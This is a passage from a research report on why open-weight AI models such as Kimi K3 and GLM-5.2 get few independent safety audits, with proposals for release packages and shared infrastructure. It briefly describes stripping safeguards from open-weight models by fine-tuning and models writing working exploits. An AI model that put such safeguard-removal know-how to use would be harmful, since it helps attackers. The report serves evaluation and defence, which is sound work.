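The K3 assessment came out sooner after launch than any other with a known date, and it had the narrowest scope of the CAISI assessments. Testing before the weights were public gave defenders early information, but the institutes had to rely on a hosting setup that limited their tests. K3 is the only model in the table whose testers attribute gaps in their testing to hosting.

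Other narrow assessments had different causes. CAISI had DeepSeek V4 Pro running on its own servers in April but published only capability and cost results in May. It included DeepSeek V4 in its safeguard and security tests two months later, as a comparison for GLM-5.2. CAISI also ran only some of the CTF-Archive puzzles on V4 Pro, without explaining why, and estimated the full score, 32%, with item response theory.

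### Where the time went

Only the GLM-5.2 assessment has separate dates for completion and publication. CAISI completed its report on July 8, 22 days after the model's release, and NIST (2026) published it on July 17. Nine of the 31 days between release and publication came after the report was complete. The published report is dated July 8 but gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so someone updated the text that day.

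The first 22 days include downloading the model, getting it to run correctly, testing it and writing the report. CAISI doesn't publish when GLM-5.2 first reproduced Z.ai's scores, which would show how much of that time was spent on hosting. For the other models, it doesn't publish when testing ended either.

Even when a deployment works perfectly, testing an agent can take days. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit tasks, with up to six hours for each. If every task took the full six hours, one pass would take 5,214 hours, or almost three and a half days with 64 tasks running at once. Institutes can save some of this time by running fewer repetitions. AISI has released a tool for this, optstop, which stops a test once the result is precise or stable enough.

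An auditor who tests a model on a slow server with a fixed time limit could underestimate what the model can do. In scoring ExploitGym, Z.ai assumed speeds of 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for K3, so K3 would need almost three times as long to write the same amount of text. K3 solved 36 tasks when given two hours for each and 70 when given six.

CAISI and AISI avoid this error by limiting how much a model reads and writes instead of how long it takes. In ExploitBench, CAISI allows 300 messages per task. In CTF-Archive, it allows a million "weighted" tokens. Output counts in full, and all input, including repeats, counts at 2%, with another 23% added for new input. An agent that wrote 300,000 tokens and read 20 million, of which one million were new, would use 930,000 of its allowance. Under these rules, a slow server delays the result but shouldn't lower the score unless requests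 time out.

Token prices are unlikely to have held the institutes back. AISI estimates that one attempt at The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million tokens, costs $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4 Pro at the developers' own prices, so ten attempts would cost about $460 and $12 respectively. AISI may have paid more because it didn't use the developers' services, but the staff time needed to set up and check a model probably costs an institute much more than these amounts.

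NIST's list in early December also had no assessment of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had released about a month earlier, on November 4. CAISI took 31 days to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2 and 36 days for Kimi K2 Thinking, so the lack of one for K3.1 Pro is not yet a sign of trouble with hosting.

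## Who is left able to audit

CAISI and AISI have published tests of only a few open-weight models, which leaves most of the auditing to everyone else. Anyone is allowed to test these models, but far fewer people may be able to. Supporters of open weights expect many volunteers. Microsoft (2026) argues in an open letter that open weights let "a broad community of researchers and developers" examine models and find their vulnerabilities. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect regulators and civil society to take part too. Neither source is neutral, because Microsoft sells access to open models and three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3.

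### How much evaluation open-weight models get

In a May 2026 review published by the research organization RAND, Paskov and colleagues examined 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They consider most existing evaluation practices a poor fit for open weights because those practices were designed for closed models. Only one family met all four of the approaches they propose instead, and most met none.

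A model family can fall short of this standard even if many people have tested it. Stephen Casper worked on the RAND review and led *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which argues that evaluators must test what a model can do after someone has tampered with it. Ordinary tests of the released version can't show this. RAND's count is therefore better evidence of a shortage of suitable tests than of a shortage of testing overall. It also doesn't separate developers' tests from outsiders'.

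Developers rarely report tests of modified models. Casper and colleagues found no such tests in the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only one whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful purposes before release. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, trained the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also found large differences in developers' safety practices and no common standard for deciding when to release weights.

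In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared developers' reports with those of outsiders. They collected 186 reports that developers had published with new open and closed models, and 248 post-release sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored each report or source from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant it omitted the subject, 1 meant it mentioned the subject vaguely, 2 meant it gave concrete results but explained little of the method, and 3 meant it gave enough detail to interpret the results.

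Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and third parties' reports scored 2.64, but much of this gap probably comes from how the study found its sources. A developer's release report got a score for every subject, including those the developer had never tested. The researchers found third-party work by searching for evaluations of each subject, and accepted only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards, so almost everything they found had results to describe. The scores also measure only how much detail a report gives, so a detailed report of a badly designed test could still score 3.

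Developers that publish a model's weights don't necessarily publish detailed tests. Release reports from developers of open-weight models averaged 1.18 for Meta, 0.77 for DeepSeek, 0.32 for Mistral and 0.29 for Z.ai. Reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading models are closed, averaged 0.74 and 0.51.

Third parties focused most on American models, followed by Chinese ones. Reuel and colleagues think this is mainly because these models are the most popular, and warn that less prominent ones get far less scrutiny. Their selection favored well-known models, but they believe the pattern would hold without that bias.

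Outside auditors can't learn some things from public weights, such as what the data labelers earned or how much electricity the training used. Only 8% of developers' release reports mentioned labor conditions, and third parties provided almost no information about them.

The study leaves out evaluations by AISI, METR and Apollo Research because they concern other subjects, such as biological weapons. Neither its figures nor RAND's are a count of independent safety audits.

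### What stops each kind of auditor

Published audits show what government institutes and some nonprofits can do. The obstacles for the other groups in the table are mostly inferred from hardware prices, providers' faults and the available tools.

| Auditor | Most realistic route | Main obstacle | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Rented servers | Early access and competing priorities | Published evaluations |
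| Funded nonprofit | Rented servers or a provider | Staff time to set up and check each model | Published audits, partly inference |
| University group | Small models on its own GPUs | Memory for the largest models | Published research, partly inference |
| Journalist or civil-society group | A provider's API | Telling the model's faults from the provider's | Inference |
| Researcher in a poorer country | Small models, a provider or a free shared service | Money for servers, and few tests in local languages | Mostly inference |

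Government institutes usually have the money and skill to audit open-weight models, but their instructions may keep them from doing so. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a new voluntary US program for reviewing AI models apparently excludes open-weight models. Little is known about the program, and CAISI tests open-weight models anyway, but the exclusion may give American developers less reason to let the government test theirs before release.

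Nonprofits can test large open-weight models if they have the staff. The Next Web reported that SaferAI did so with GLM-5.2. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the fixes. Even if each release cost the roughly $1,000 that Epoch mentions, the total would be about $6,000, less than a week's rent for the cheapest server that can hold Kimi K3. The salaries for designing such a test and confirming that the exploits work probably cost much more.

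University researchers often have skills that other small auditors lack. They can read activations, compute gradients and fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters on equipment that many departments own. To do the same with a model as large as K3, they would need a grant, a partner with a bigger cluster or a shared service that hosts it. They could spend that effort on a smaller model instead, and would probably finish sooner.

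A newspaper or campaign group will probably use a provider's API, which it can afford if its questions are as short as Parikh's. If a reporter finds that a model gives worse medical advice in Spanish than in English, the developer could reply that the provider had compressed the model, added hidden instructions or cut its answers short. The reporter could repeat the questions with several providers, which would cost little and rule out a fault limited to one of them. But several providers may run the same engine with the same fault, so the reporter might still need someone who can run the weights to support a serious accusation.

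Researchers in poorer countries face the same dollar prices with smaller budgets. Downloading K3's 1.56 TB over a 50-megabit connection would take almost three days, although researchers who rent a server abroad can download the model straight to it. Tse and colleagues expect open weights to help developing regions study models and adapt them to languages that commercial developers neglect. This seems realistic for small models. For larger ones, providers and free services such as NDIF may be the only affordable options, and they may not host a version adapted to a local language.

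Auditors in these countries may also have to write their own tests. Reuel and colleagues interviewed only ten people, all connected with model developers, and one said that evaluation resources are poorer for certain regions. The researchers also got far fewer responses from outside Europe and North America, so their interviews are weak evidence about what independent auditors in these countries need.

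### Access proposals made for closed models

Most proposals for helping outside testers are designed for closed models, where a company decides who may examine the model. One such proposal is structured access, in which the company keeps the weights but lets approved researchers do more than ordinary customers can, such as read some of the model's internal numerical values. This access is often provided through a special research API.

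Companies' terms of use can forbid red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and a researcher who does it may lose their account or be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes a legal safe harbor, in which companies promise not to sue or suspend people who do this work in good faith.

An auditor who runs a model on their own hardware has no account that a company could suspend. One who uses a provider or rents GPUs is bound by that company's terms, which may prohibit the harmful requests needed to test safeguards. A safe-harbor promise from Moonshot AI would not bind other companies that host K3, so a safe harbor for open-weight models would have to cover hosting companies as well as developers.

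*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard reports of the flaws outsiders find, company programs that accept reports about many kinds of flaws, and a way to share each report with everyone it affects. A company with a closed model can then fix the flaw for all its users at once. Tse and colleagues note that a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers adopt it.

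A report on a flaw in an open-weight model may therefore have to reach the developer, the engine's maintainers, hosting companies and people who have published modified copies. Some of this already happens informally. For example, users reported errors in gpt-oss's chat template on its Hugging Face page, and engineers from OpenAI and Hugging Face replied there.

In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposed three levels of access for outside evaluators:

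- At AL1, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, and get minimal information about the model.
- At AL2, they also see some internal values, such as token probabilities, and get substantial information.
- At AL3, they can read activations, compute gradients and fine-tune the model, and get comprehensive information, which could include details of its training data and the company's own test results.

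According to the paper, the time evaluators have with a model ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An open-weight model doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels. Anyone with the weights has permission to do everything AL3 allows, but the developer may disclose no more about its training data and internal tests than an AL1 evaluator would learn. Outsiders may have no time to audit the model before release but unlimited time afterward.

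The levels are also defined as if somebody were already running the model. The company runs a closed model itself, so an AL1 evaluator can start sending prompts as soon as the company grants access. An auditor with K3's weights has much broader permission but may be unable to send even one prompt because they lack a server.

The proposals reasonably concentrate on closed models, whose developers can refuse access altogether. Much of the January paper covers companies' reasons for denying access. For example, token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and an evaluator could misuse a version that doesn't refuse requests. These objections are weak once the developer has published the weights.

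Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given outside evaluators much more support. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

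Embedded evaluators can presumably use a deployment the company already maintains and ask its engineers when a score looks wrong. Independent auditors of K3 have no such arrangement with Moonshot, but they can choose any test and publish the result without showing the company a draft. Very few organizations have the embedded evaluators' greater access, which depends on the company's continued cooperation. METR is on both companies' lists.

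The nearest equivalent for an open-weight model was Z.ai's decision to let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before release. Tse and colleagues recommend considering this kind of early access for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra precautions. Early access would help outsiders more if they could keep the working setup after the weights came out, so they could repeat their tests on the public version.

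### Is friction the main barrier?

Software and hosting problems could be the main reason open-weight models get so few independent audits. Money, skills, incentives, legal risk and lack of interest could also explain it, and the evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

Developers already have their own models running, so if software and hosting were the main obstacles, they should report many more tests of modified models than they do. Casper and colleagues note that a fine-tuning attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, although it would cost far more on a model as large as K3. Thorough testing is harder because an attacker can vary the training data, the number of steps and many other settings, and nobody can try every combination. Still, most developers of frontier open-weight models don't report even one fine-tuning attack.

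Incentives explain this better. An employee of one for-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Other interviewees said companies avoid some subjects because the results could embarrass them. The interviews were about social impacts, but a company has similar reasons not to publish a test showing that its model becomes dangerous after an hour of fine-tuning. Developers may also run such tests and keep the results private.

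Outsiders have different incentives. A researcher who spends two months getting a new model to run may have nothing to publish, while a new method tested on an old model can become a paper. This is an inference, but it fits Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' finding that many interpretability researchers used weak models when better ones were available. If setup took two days instead of two months, the researcher might well audit the newer model.

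Lack of money is also hard to separate from technical difficulty as a barrier, because money can solve many technical problems. A larger server avoids the need for quantization, and a hired engineer can repair a parser. A university group that already knows how to run K3 may need only the money to rent a server. A grant for computing time would help a newspaper much less if nobody there can check a chat template.

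Auditing now takes less technical skill, at least for small models, because AI agents like the one Li and colleagues used can repair the code cheaply. But someone still has to decide whether the results are right. Developers can be short of staff too; one nonprofit developer told Reuel and colleagues that it lacked research personnel for social-impact evaluations.

Legal risk is probably a minor barrier to self-hosted tests, since auditors don't need the developer's permission to run them. The risk may be greater for auditors who send harmful requests to a hosting provider, or who publish a modified model so that others can check their work.

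Lack of interest is the best explanation for the thousands of obscure models that nobody audits. Software barriers can only stop people who want to test a model. Casper and colleagues add that it is hard to evaluate every model because there are so many, their architectures vary, and new ones constantly appear. Even Hugging Face struggles to find and remove models that break its rules.

The effects of popularity and friction are difficult to separate among well-known models, because engineers also support popular models first. For example, CAISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and Epoch AI all tested GLM-5.3's hacking ability, whereas AISI and CAISI published only a preliminary assessment of K3. GLM-5.3 was easier to host, but it was also much better at writing exploits, which gave security researchers a stronger reason to test it.

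Software and hosting problems are therefore unlikely to be the main reason that most open-weight models go unaudited. They matter most for large or unusual models that many people want to test soon after release. For those models, they help determine who can run tests, how much testers can cover and whether the results are right. They may delay a government institute by a few weeks but lead a small group to abandon the audit.

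### Friction as a brake on misuse

Anything that makes a model hard to run also hinders people who want to misuse it. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes much computing power and expertise. On this view, making K3 easier to run would help some criminals as well as auditors.

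The main reply comes from the same framework, which sorts users into four groups: ordinary users, who rely on existing software and published jailbreaks; skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on one server; professional teams, who can fully retrain or edit it; and well-resourced actors, who have resources comparable to those of the model's developer. If a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the modified copy, everyone else can download it without knowing how to make one. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gave a similar warning in 2024.

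People already often strip safeguards from open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues report hundreds of versions of gpt-oss alone with the safeguards removed. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a few dozen training examples can undo current tamper-resistant training in minutes.

A modified copy of K3 needs as large a server as the original, unless someone compresses it. This requirement still limits how many people can run the model, even though it no longer protects the safeguards. An ordinary user could instead pay a host that serves the modified copy, but a host is easier to shut down than a file that many people have copied, so the hardware requirement offers some protection. It offers much less against a criminal group that can spend $9,000 to rent a server for a week.

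Attackers can also accept a less reliable setup than auditors can. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while defenders must guard against every route. A similar imbalance applies to running the model. A compressed copy with a faulty chat template may still write a working exploit, which is all the attacker needs, but an auditor who tests that copy may publish a wrong result.

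Many independent auditors would count as skilled developers with a single server in Tse and colleagues' classification, while the attackers who worry governments most belong to the two groups above them. These barriers are therefore likely to stop a small auditor before a well-funded attacker. Lowering them would still help some less capable attackers, so it matters how they are lowered. Better support in vLLM benefits everyone who downloads a model. Published reference outputs would mainly benefit auditors, because an attacker rarely needs to prove that a copy matches the original.

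## Shared infrastructure and release requirements

Teams that test large open-weight models keep solving the same problems separately. According to AISI, evaluators need somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to manage calls to providers, and computers that can host the models. It says every team builds much of this from scratch. Shared software, reference data and computing time could reduce that work. Each covers only some of the steps from checkpoint to score, so auditors still have to check the rest themselves.

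### Common harnesses

AISI published its harness, Inspect, in May 2024. Inspect runs multi-step tests, scores the results and keeps a detailed log. METR has built a cloud platform on it, and Apollo Research dropped its internal framework after trying Inspect for three months. Epoch AI also uses Inspect, and publishes its task definitions and many of its logs.

A companion library, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests. Some users run them to confirm that they have set up a new model correctly before they start testing it, according to *Inspect Evals*, a 2025 funding proposal from Arcadia Impact, which then managed the library. The library also works on a machine with no network access, which suits an audit with secret questions or an untrusted model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* (2026) explains how to download the test data on one computer and copy it to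 another.

The other widely used harness, lm-evaluation-harness, comes from the research group EleutherAI. The group's *A framework for evaluating language models* lists over 60 academic benchmarks, which users can run through Transformers, vLLM or a commercial API.

Two auditors who use the same version of a harness with the same options should send the same prompts and apply the same scoring rules, which removes a potentially large source of error. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) cites the case of LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on the MMLU exam in one harness and 48.8 in another.

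A shared harness scores whatever a deployment returns, so it can't correct a faulty deployment. Batzner and colleagues found an example when they reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a harness developed at Stanford University. On one reasoning test, the official records for the Pythia models contained only empty answers, which HELM had reasonably scored as zero. The software that served the models had lost their answers. When the researchers ran the same models locally, the models produced real answers and earned low scores above zero.

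On another benchmark, the local and official runs followed the same HELM recipe but used different questions, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows from which HELM picked its examples. An auditor therefore needs to save the questions as well as the recipe.

A score below chance can be a sign of formatting problems. On GPQA-Diamond, where random guessing gets 25%, Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat. Epoch attributes the low score to poorly formatted answers, which get no credit from its harness. A wrong chat template could have the same effect, and an auditor would need the raw answers to tell which had happened.

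Harnesses also break when the software around them changes. Users told Arcadia Impact that some evaluations stopped working when a Hugging Face package moved to version 4.0.0, and that others can start giving different results without anyone noticing. A May 2026 release of EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness had to change how it imports vLLM's chat-template code (EleutherAI, 2026). According to EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026), the basic package no longer includes Transformers or PyTorch. This is simpler for people who test through an API, but auditors who self-host must install a suitable engine separately.

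Important evaluation software can depend on very few people. In September 2025, AISI, CAISI and METR were all using Inspect Evals, but Arcadia Impact had requested funding for three full-time staff and received enough for 1.2. It sought another $50,000, which individual grantmakers provided. The nonprofit Generality Labs now maintains the library and accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Other users can report a fault and upload logs showing it, but they can't submit a fix.

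AISI's Engineering Playbook deals more directly with hosting. It describes how the institute runs evaluations, isolates untrusted code, manages calls to providers, gives researchers a place to work, and serves the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. AISI has published some of the code, and a small team can adopt one part without the others, but the team still has to find the hardware and someone who can operate it.

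### A shared format for results

Even a careful audit is hard to compare with others if nobody recorded how the model was run. Batzner and colleagues created a common file format that records who ran a test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings they used and how they calculated the score. It can also store individual prompts and answers. Converters turn logs from Inspect, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness into this format, so auditors who use those tools have little extra work.

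By May 2026, the project had collected more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. In 98% of the results, the provider or platform was missing or marked as unknown. With each of the 31 original reporting formats weighted equally, this information was present in 27% of results on average, so a few very large sources account for much of the missing information. By the same measure, temperature and maximum output length each appeared in 23% of results.

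The format can't recover information that evaluators never saved. Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because strict requirements would exclude most existing results. Readers can see that a setting is missing, but not whether it explains an odd score.

Recording the method of calculation can prevent some false alarms. Engineers often check quantized models by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better:

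perplexity = e^(total prediction loss ÷ N)

Some programs calculate perplexity by averaging the model's prediction loss over the number of tokens, while others average it over the number of words. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 by the first method and 8.79 by the second, from the same predictions. An auditor who measured 8.79 and compared it with a published 5.47 could wrongly conclude that compression had damaged the model.

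For an open-weight model, the auditor should also record the checkpoint's revision, the weights' precision and the chat template's version. The format has a place for extra details like these. It keeps conflicting results side by side, so readers can compare the settings that might explain the difference. The format's maintainers correct errors openly without overwriting the original record.

### Published scores as a reference

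An auditor who reproduces a developer's score has some evidence that the deployment works, but a failure to reproduce it is hard to interpret without the developer's settings. Epoch AI had this problem with a closed model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond, while Epoch averaged 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of three points. Epoch thinks the settings differed, but says the exact cause is hard to find because evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature.

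With an open-weight model, a ten-point gap could also come from the auditor's engine, template or hardware. Exact settings would rule out some of these explanations. Reference outputs would rule out more, because the auditor could compare tokens and find where the two deployments first differ. Both developers and outsiders can supply such material. Moonshot AI provides tests for companies that host its models, and Gao and colleagues published reference answers for five models.

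### A minimal release package

The package in this table, which is not an existing standard, combines remedies for the faults that engineers and auditors found in Kimi K2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V3.2-Exp and other models.

| Part | Contents | Faults it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned container | Exact versions of the engine, libraries and model code, with the recipe for rebuilding it | Missing or conflicting packages |
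| Template and parser tests | Conversations with their correct token sequences, and raw outputs with the correct tool calls | Missing markers, mixed-up tool results and lost calls |
| Reference outputs | Answers to fixed prompts, with token probabilities, from each supported type of processor | Wrong model code, damaged weights and unannounced quantization |
| Settings file | Every setting behind each published score, including the scaffold | Cut-off answers, dropped reasoning and the wrong reasoning effort |
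| Smaller configuration | A tested way to run the model on less hardware, with measured differences from the full version | Untested compression that changes refusals or accuracy |

The template tests would be the cheapest part, because they need neither the weights nor a GPU. A developer could publish a few hundred conversations chosen to expose template errors, along with the correct token sequence for each, which the auditor's software should reproduce exactly. The conversations should include tools that finish out of order, a "developer" message, a tool call with no accompanying text, and a web page that contains the text of a special marker. The parser tests would start from raw text, such as K2's "search:2", and check whether the harness receives a usable tool call.

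Checking reference outputs requires a running model but little computing time. A developer could publish 100 answers of 300 tokens each, generated at temperature zero. The auditor would then feed each prompt and answer into their own deployment and count how often its most likely next token matches the published one. This reverses the method in *DiFR* by treating the developer's copy as the trusted one, so the auditor wouldn't need a second server. In *DiFR*, more than 98% of tokens matched between correct deployments.

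With 30,000 tokens and an expected match rate of 98%, the standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 30,000), or about 0.08 percentage points. The true error is larger because mismatches within an answer are probably correlated, but even if the tokens were equivalent to only 3,000 independent ones, it would be about 0.26 points. CAISI's standard error for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond was two points. Comparing tokens would therefore reveal much smaller faults than the benchmark, although it wouldn't show whether they mattered for safety.

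Some of the prompts should be very long, because short ones can miss faults like DeepSeek's indexer error. The developer should also generate the answers with the deployment that produced its published scores, not with separate demonstration code.

Auditors who use a provider often can't feed in a prewritten answer and read its probabilities. For them, the developer could include ten ordinary answers for each of 25 prompts, which is enough for the model equality test. An auditing organization would ideally keep a second, private set of prompts and answers that a dishonest provider couldn't recognize.

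The settings file should cover at least one safeguard test as well as the usual capability scores. CAISI had no published refusal score to check GLM-5.2 against. Refusal rates on an existing public set of harmful requests would be enough, so developers wouldn't have to publish dangerous answers.

The smaller configuration could be a compressed version for testing behavior, published with refusal rates for both it and the original, or a few of the model's layers for testing software. If all of K3's layers were the same size, four of its 93 would take about 67 GB and fit on one 80 GB GPU. Their output would be nonsense, but an engineer could compare their internal values with the developer's before renting a full server. Four layers might not test K3's attention residuals properly, because the residuals draw on results from many earlier layers.

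The organization being tested would supply the whole package, so an auditor should be able to read the container's recipe and rebuild it, and should run it without network access when the test material is secret. The package can't expose a backdoor that the developer trained into the weights, because the reference outputs would come from the same weights.

### Public computing and early access

Even with a perfect release package, auditors need a machine to run the model on. The largest public system in the UK for this work is Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Its designers intended it for running models as well as training them. The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* says researchers can use familiar tools on it, including vLLM and those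 from Hugging Face.

Fitting K3's 1,561 GB of weights in GPU memory would take five of Isambard-AI's nodes. Each node has 864 GB of memory, but more than half of it belongs to the main processors and is much slower. The four GPUs in each node have 96 GB each, so the weights alone need 17 GPUs. A 32-GPU setup like Spheron's would take eight nodes, or less than 1% of the machine.

Software could be the harder problem. Isambard's guide *Distributed inference* explains how to serve a model on one node or several, and pins vLLM to version 0.15.1. vLLM's instructions for K3 mention version 0.30.0, so an auditor probably couldn't run K3 by following the guide exactly. A release package that included a container tested on the GH200's Arm processors would help.

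The UK plans to add a £750 million AI supercomputer in 2030, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. It will join Isambard-AI in the AI Research Resource, the country's pool of public AI computing. In the United States, the National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 to give researchers and educators computing time and other resources. European countries share supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. These programs normally require an application, which suits planned studies better than urgent tests of newly released models. A standing allocation for audits would avoid the delay of applying.

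A research platform can also share a working configuration. NRP's *Managing AI Models* gives the settings for serving a MiniMax model on four A100s, with rules for choosing the amount of memory and the number of processor threads. Another institution with similar GPUs could copy these settings. The National Deep Inference Fabric hosts the model itself for researchers who need access to its internals.

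Credits from a rental company would be simpler for an auditor who already knows how to run the model. The company could leave the choice of tests and the publication of results to the auditor. A newsroom with no engineer would get more from a hosted model with someone to answer technical questions.

The developer could provide that service between launching a model and publishing its weights. It could run the release container for approved auditors, who would then use the same container on their own servers to confirm their results. The terms would need to allow long agent tests and harmful requests, so that hosting didn't limit the tests as it did with K3.

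### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union published the final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with its AI Act. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, developers that sign the Code agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it. The Code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process, but does not define these terms. The paper links the three to its own access levels, which range from simple prompting to full access to the model's internals.

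AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations, calls for enough technical access to assess the characteristics being tested, but it doesn't specify which kind of access each test needs. Such standards can still save time because they leave the developer and evaluator less to negotiate.

*Beyond the Binary* describes the Code as voluntary and says its advice on safety measures before release applies to both open and closed models. Because developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release, the Code encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. The French company Mistral has reportedly committed to the Code. In July 2025, it was unclear how many other open-weight developers would.

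Even a vague promise of access to a closed model can give outsiders something they didn't have, but the Code's wording doesn't settle what "appropriate" access means for open-weight models. A developer could argue that a download link already provides the deepest access possible. An evaluator could reply that access isn't "appropriate" if nobody can run the files correctly. The evaluator's reading would support requiring reference outputs, a working container or temporary hosting. "Clear documentation" is the most promising basis for the release package, since a template test is documentation that a computer can check.

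Definitions of openness have the same weakness. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, has published a definition of open-source AI that requires much more than weights. *Beyond the Binary* also describes attempts to grade models by the availability of their weights, code and data and by the restrictions in their licenses. These standards measure disclosure, so DeepSeek's public demonstration code for V3.2-Exp would have counted in the model's favor even while it contained the indexer error.

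Solaiman and colleagues' framework treats technical usability as a separate matter but doesn't score it. An openness grade could score it with a simple trial in which someone outside the company gets the published files and a specified server, follows the instructions, and tries to reproduce the reference outputs. The grade could include how long this took and how many undocumented changes it required. This trial would favor developers with conventional models, so the grade should also include a note on how unusual the architecture is.

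### US proposals for testing Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees found that these models' behavior and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." Their 12 recommendations include evaluating Chinese models systematically and creating an AI bill of materials (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The bill of materials would help buyers identify the models in a product and their origins.

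A bill of materials would make some audits much easier to start. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the example of Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Anysphere built on a model from Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer worked it out. An auditor who knew the base model could compare it with the product and look for changes. But the base model's name and country of origin wouldn't be enough to reproduce the product, which also depends on its fine-tuning, template and engine.

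Systematic testing would be a large job. DoorDash told the committees that it had spent at least $5,000 on each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed. CAISI took 31 days to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2. At that rate, one team working on one family at a time would need more than two years to cover DoorDash's list. Teams can overlap their work and test small models faster, but developers would release new versions in the meantime.

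The think tank CNAS (2026) wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. With the present setup, that would allow only a narrow test. One pass through the exploit tasks that Z.ai used for GLM-5.3 could take longer than 72 hours, even with 64 tasks running at once. The department might be able to publish a first estimate in time if it had early access or the developer supplied a tested release package, and a fuller assessment could follow. CNAS also recommends security-testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. These practices could give auditors better evidence about a provider's deployment.

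Congress is considering related bills. One, approved by the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would require the Commerce Department to assess foreign adversaries' models for risks including censorship, inaccuracy, weak safeguards and dangerous capabilities, according to the office of Rep. Gabe Evans. Another House bill would have NIST and the Energy Department set up AI security testbeds with federal laboratories and private companies, and would fund maintenance of critical open-source packages, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If inference engines and harnesses qualified, this funding could help with the staffing problem at projects like Inspect Evals.

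More government testing wouldn't necessarily give the public more results. Khanna (2026), a Democratic House member, complained in an August letter to the Commerce Department that CAISI no longer publishes its findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. CAISI covered censorship in its 2025 reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking but not in its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

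Not every proposal would help independent auditors. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the two committee chairmen want American developers of open-weight models to have access to federal computing resources. Auditors would benefit only if the government included them. The chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. Without an exception for testing, that could stop a federally funded laboratory from examining those models.

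### Objections to requirements

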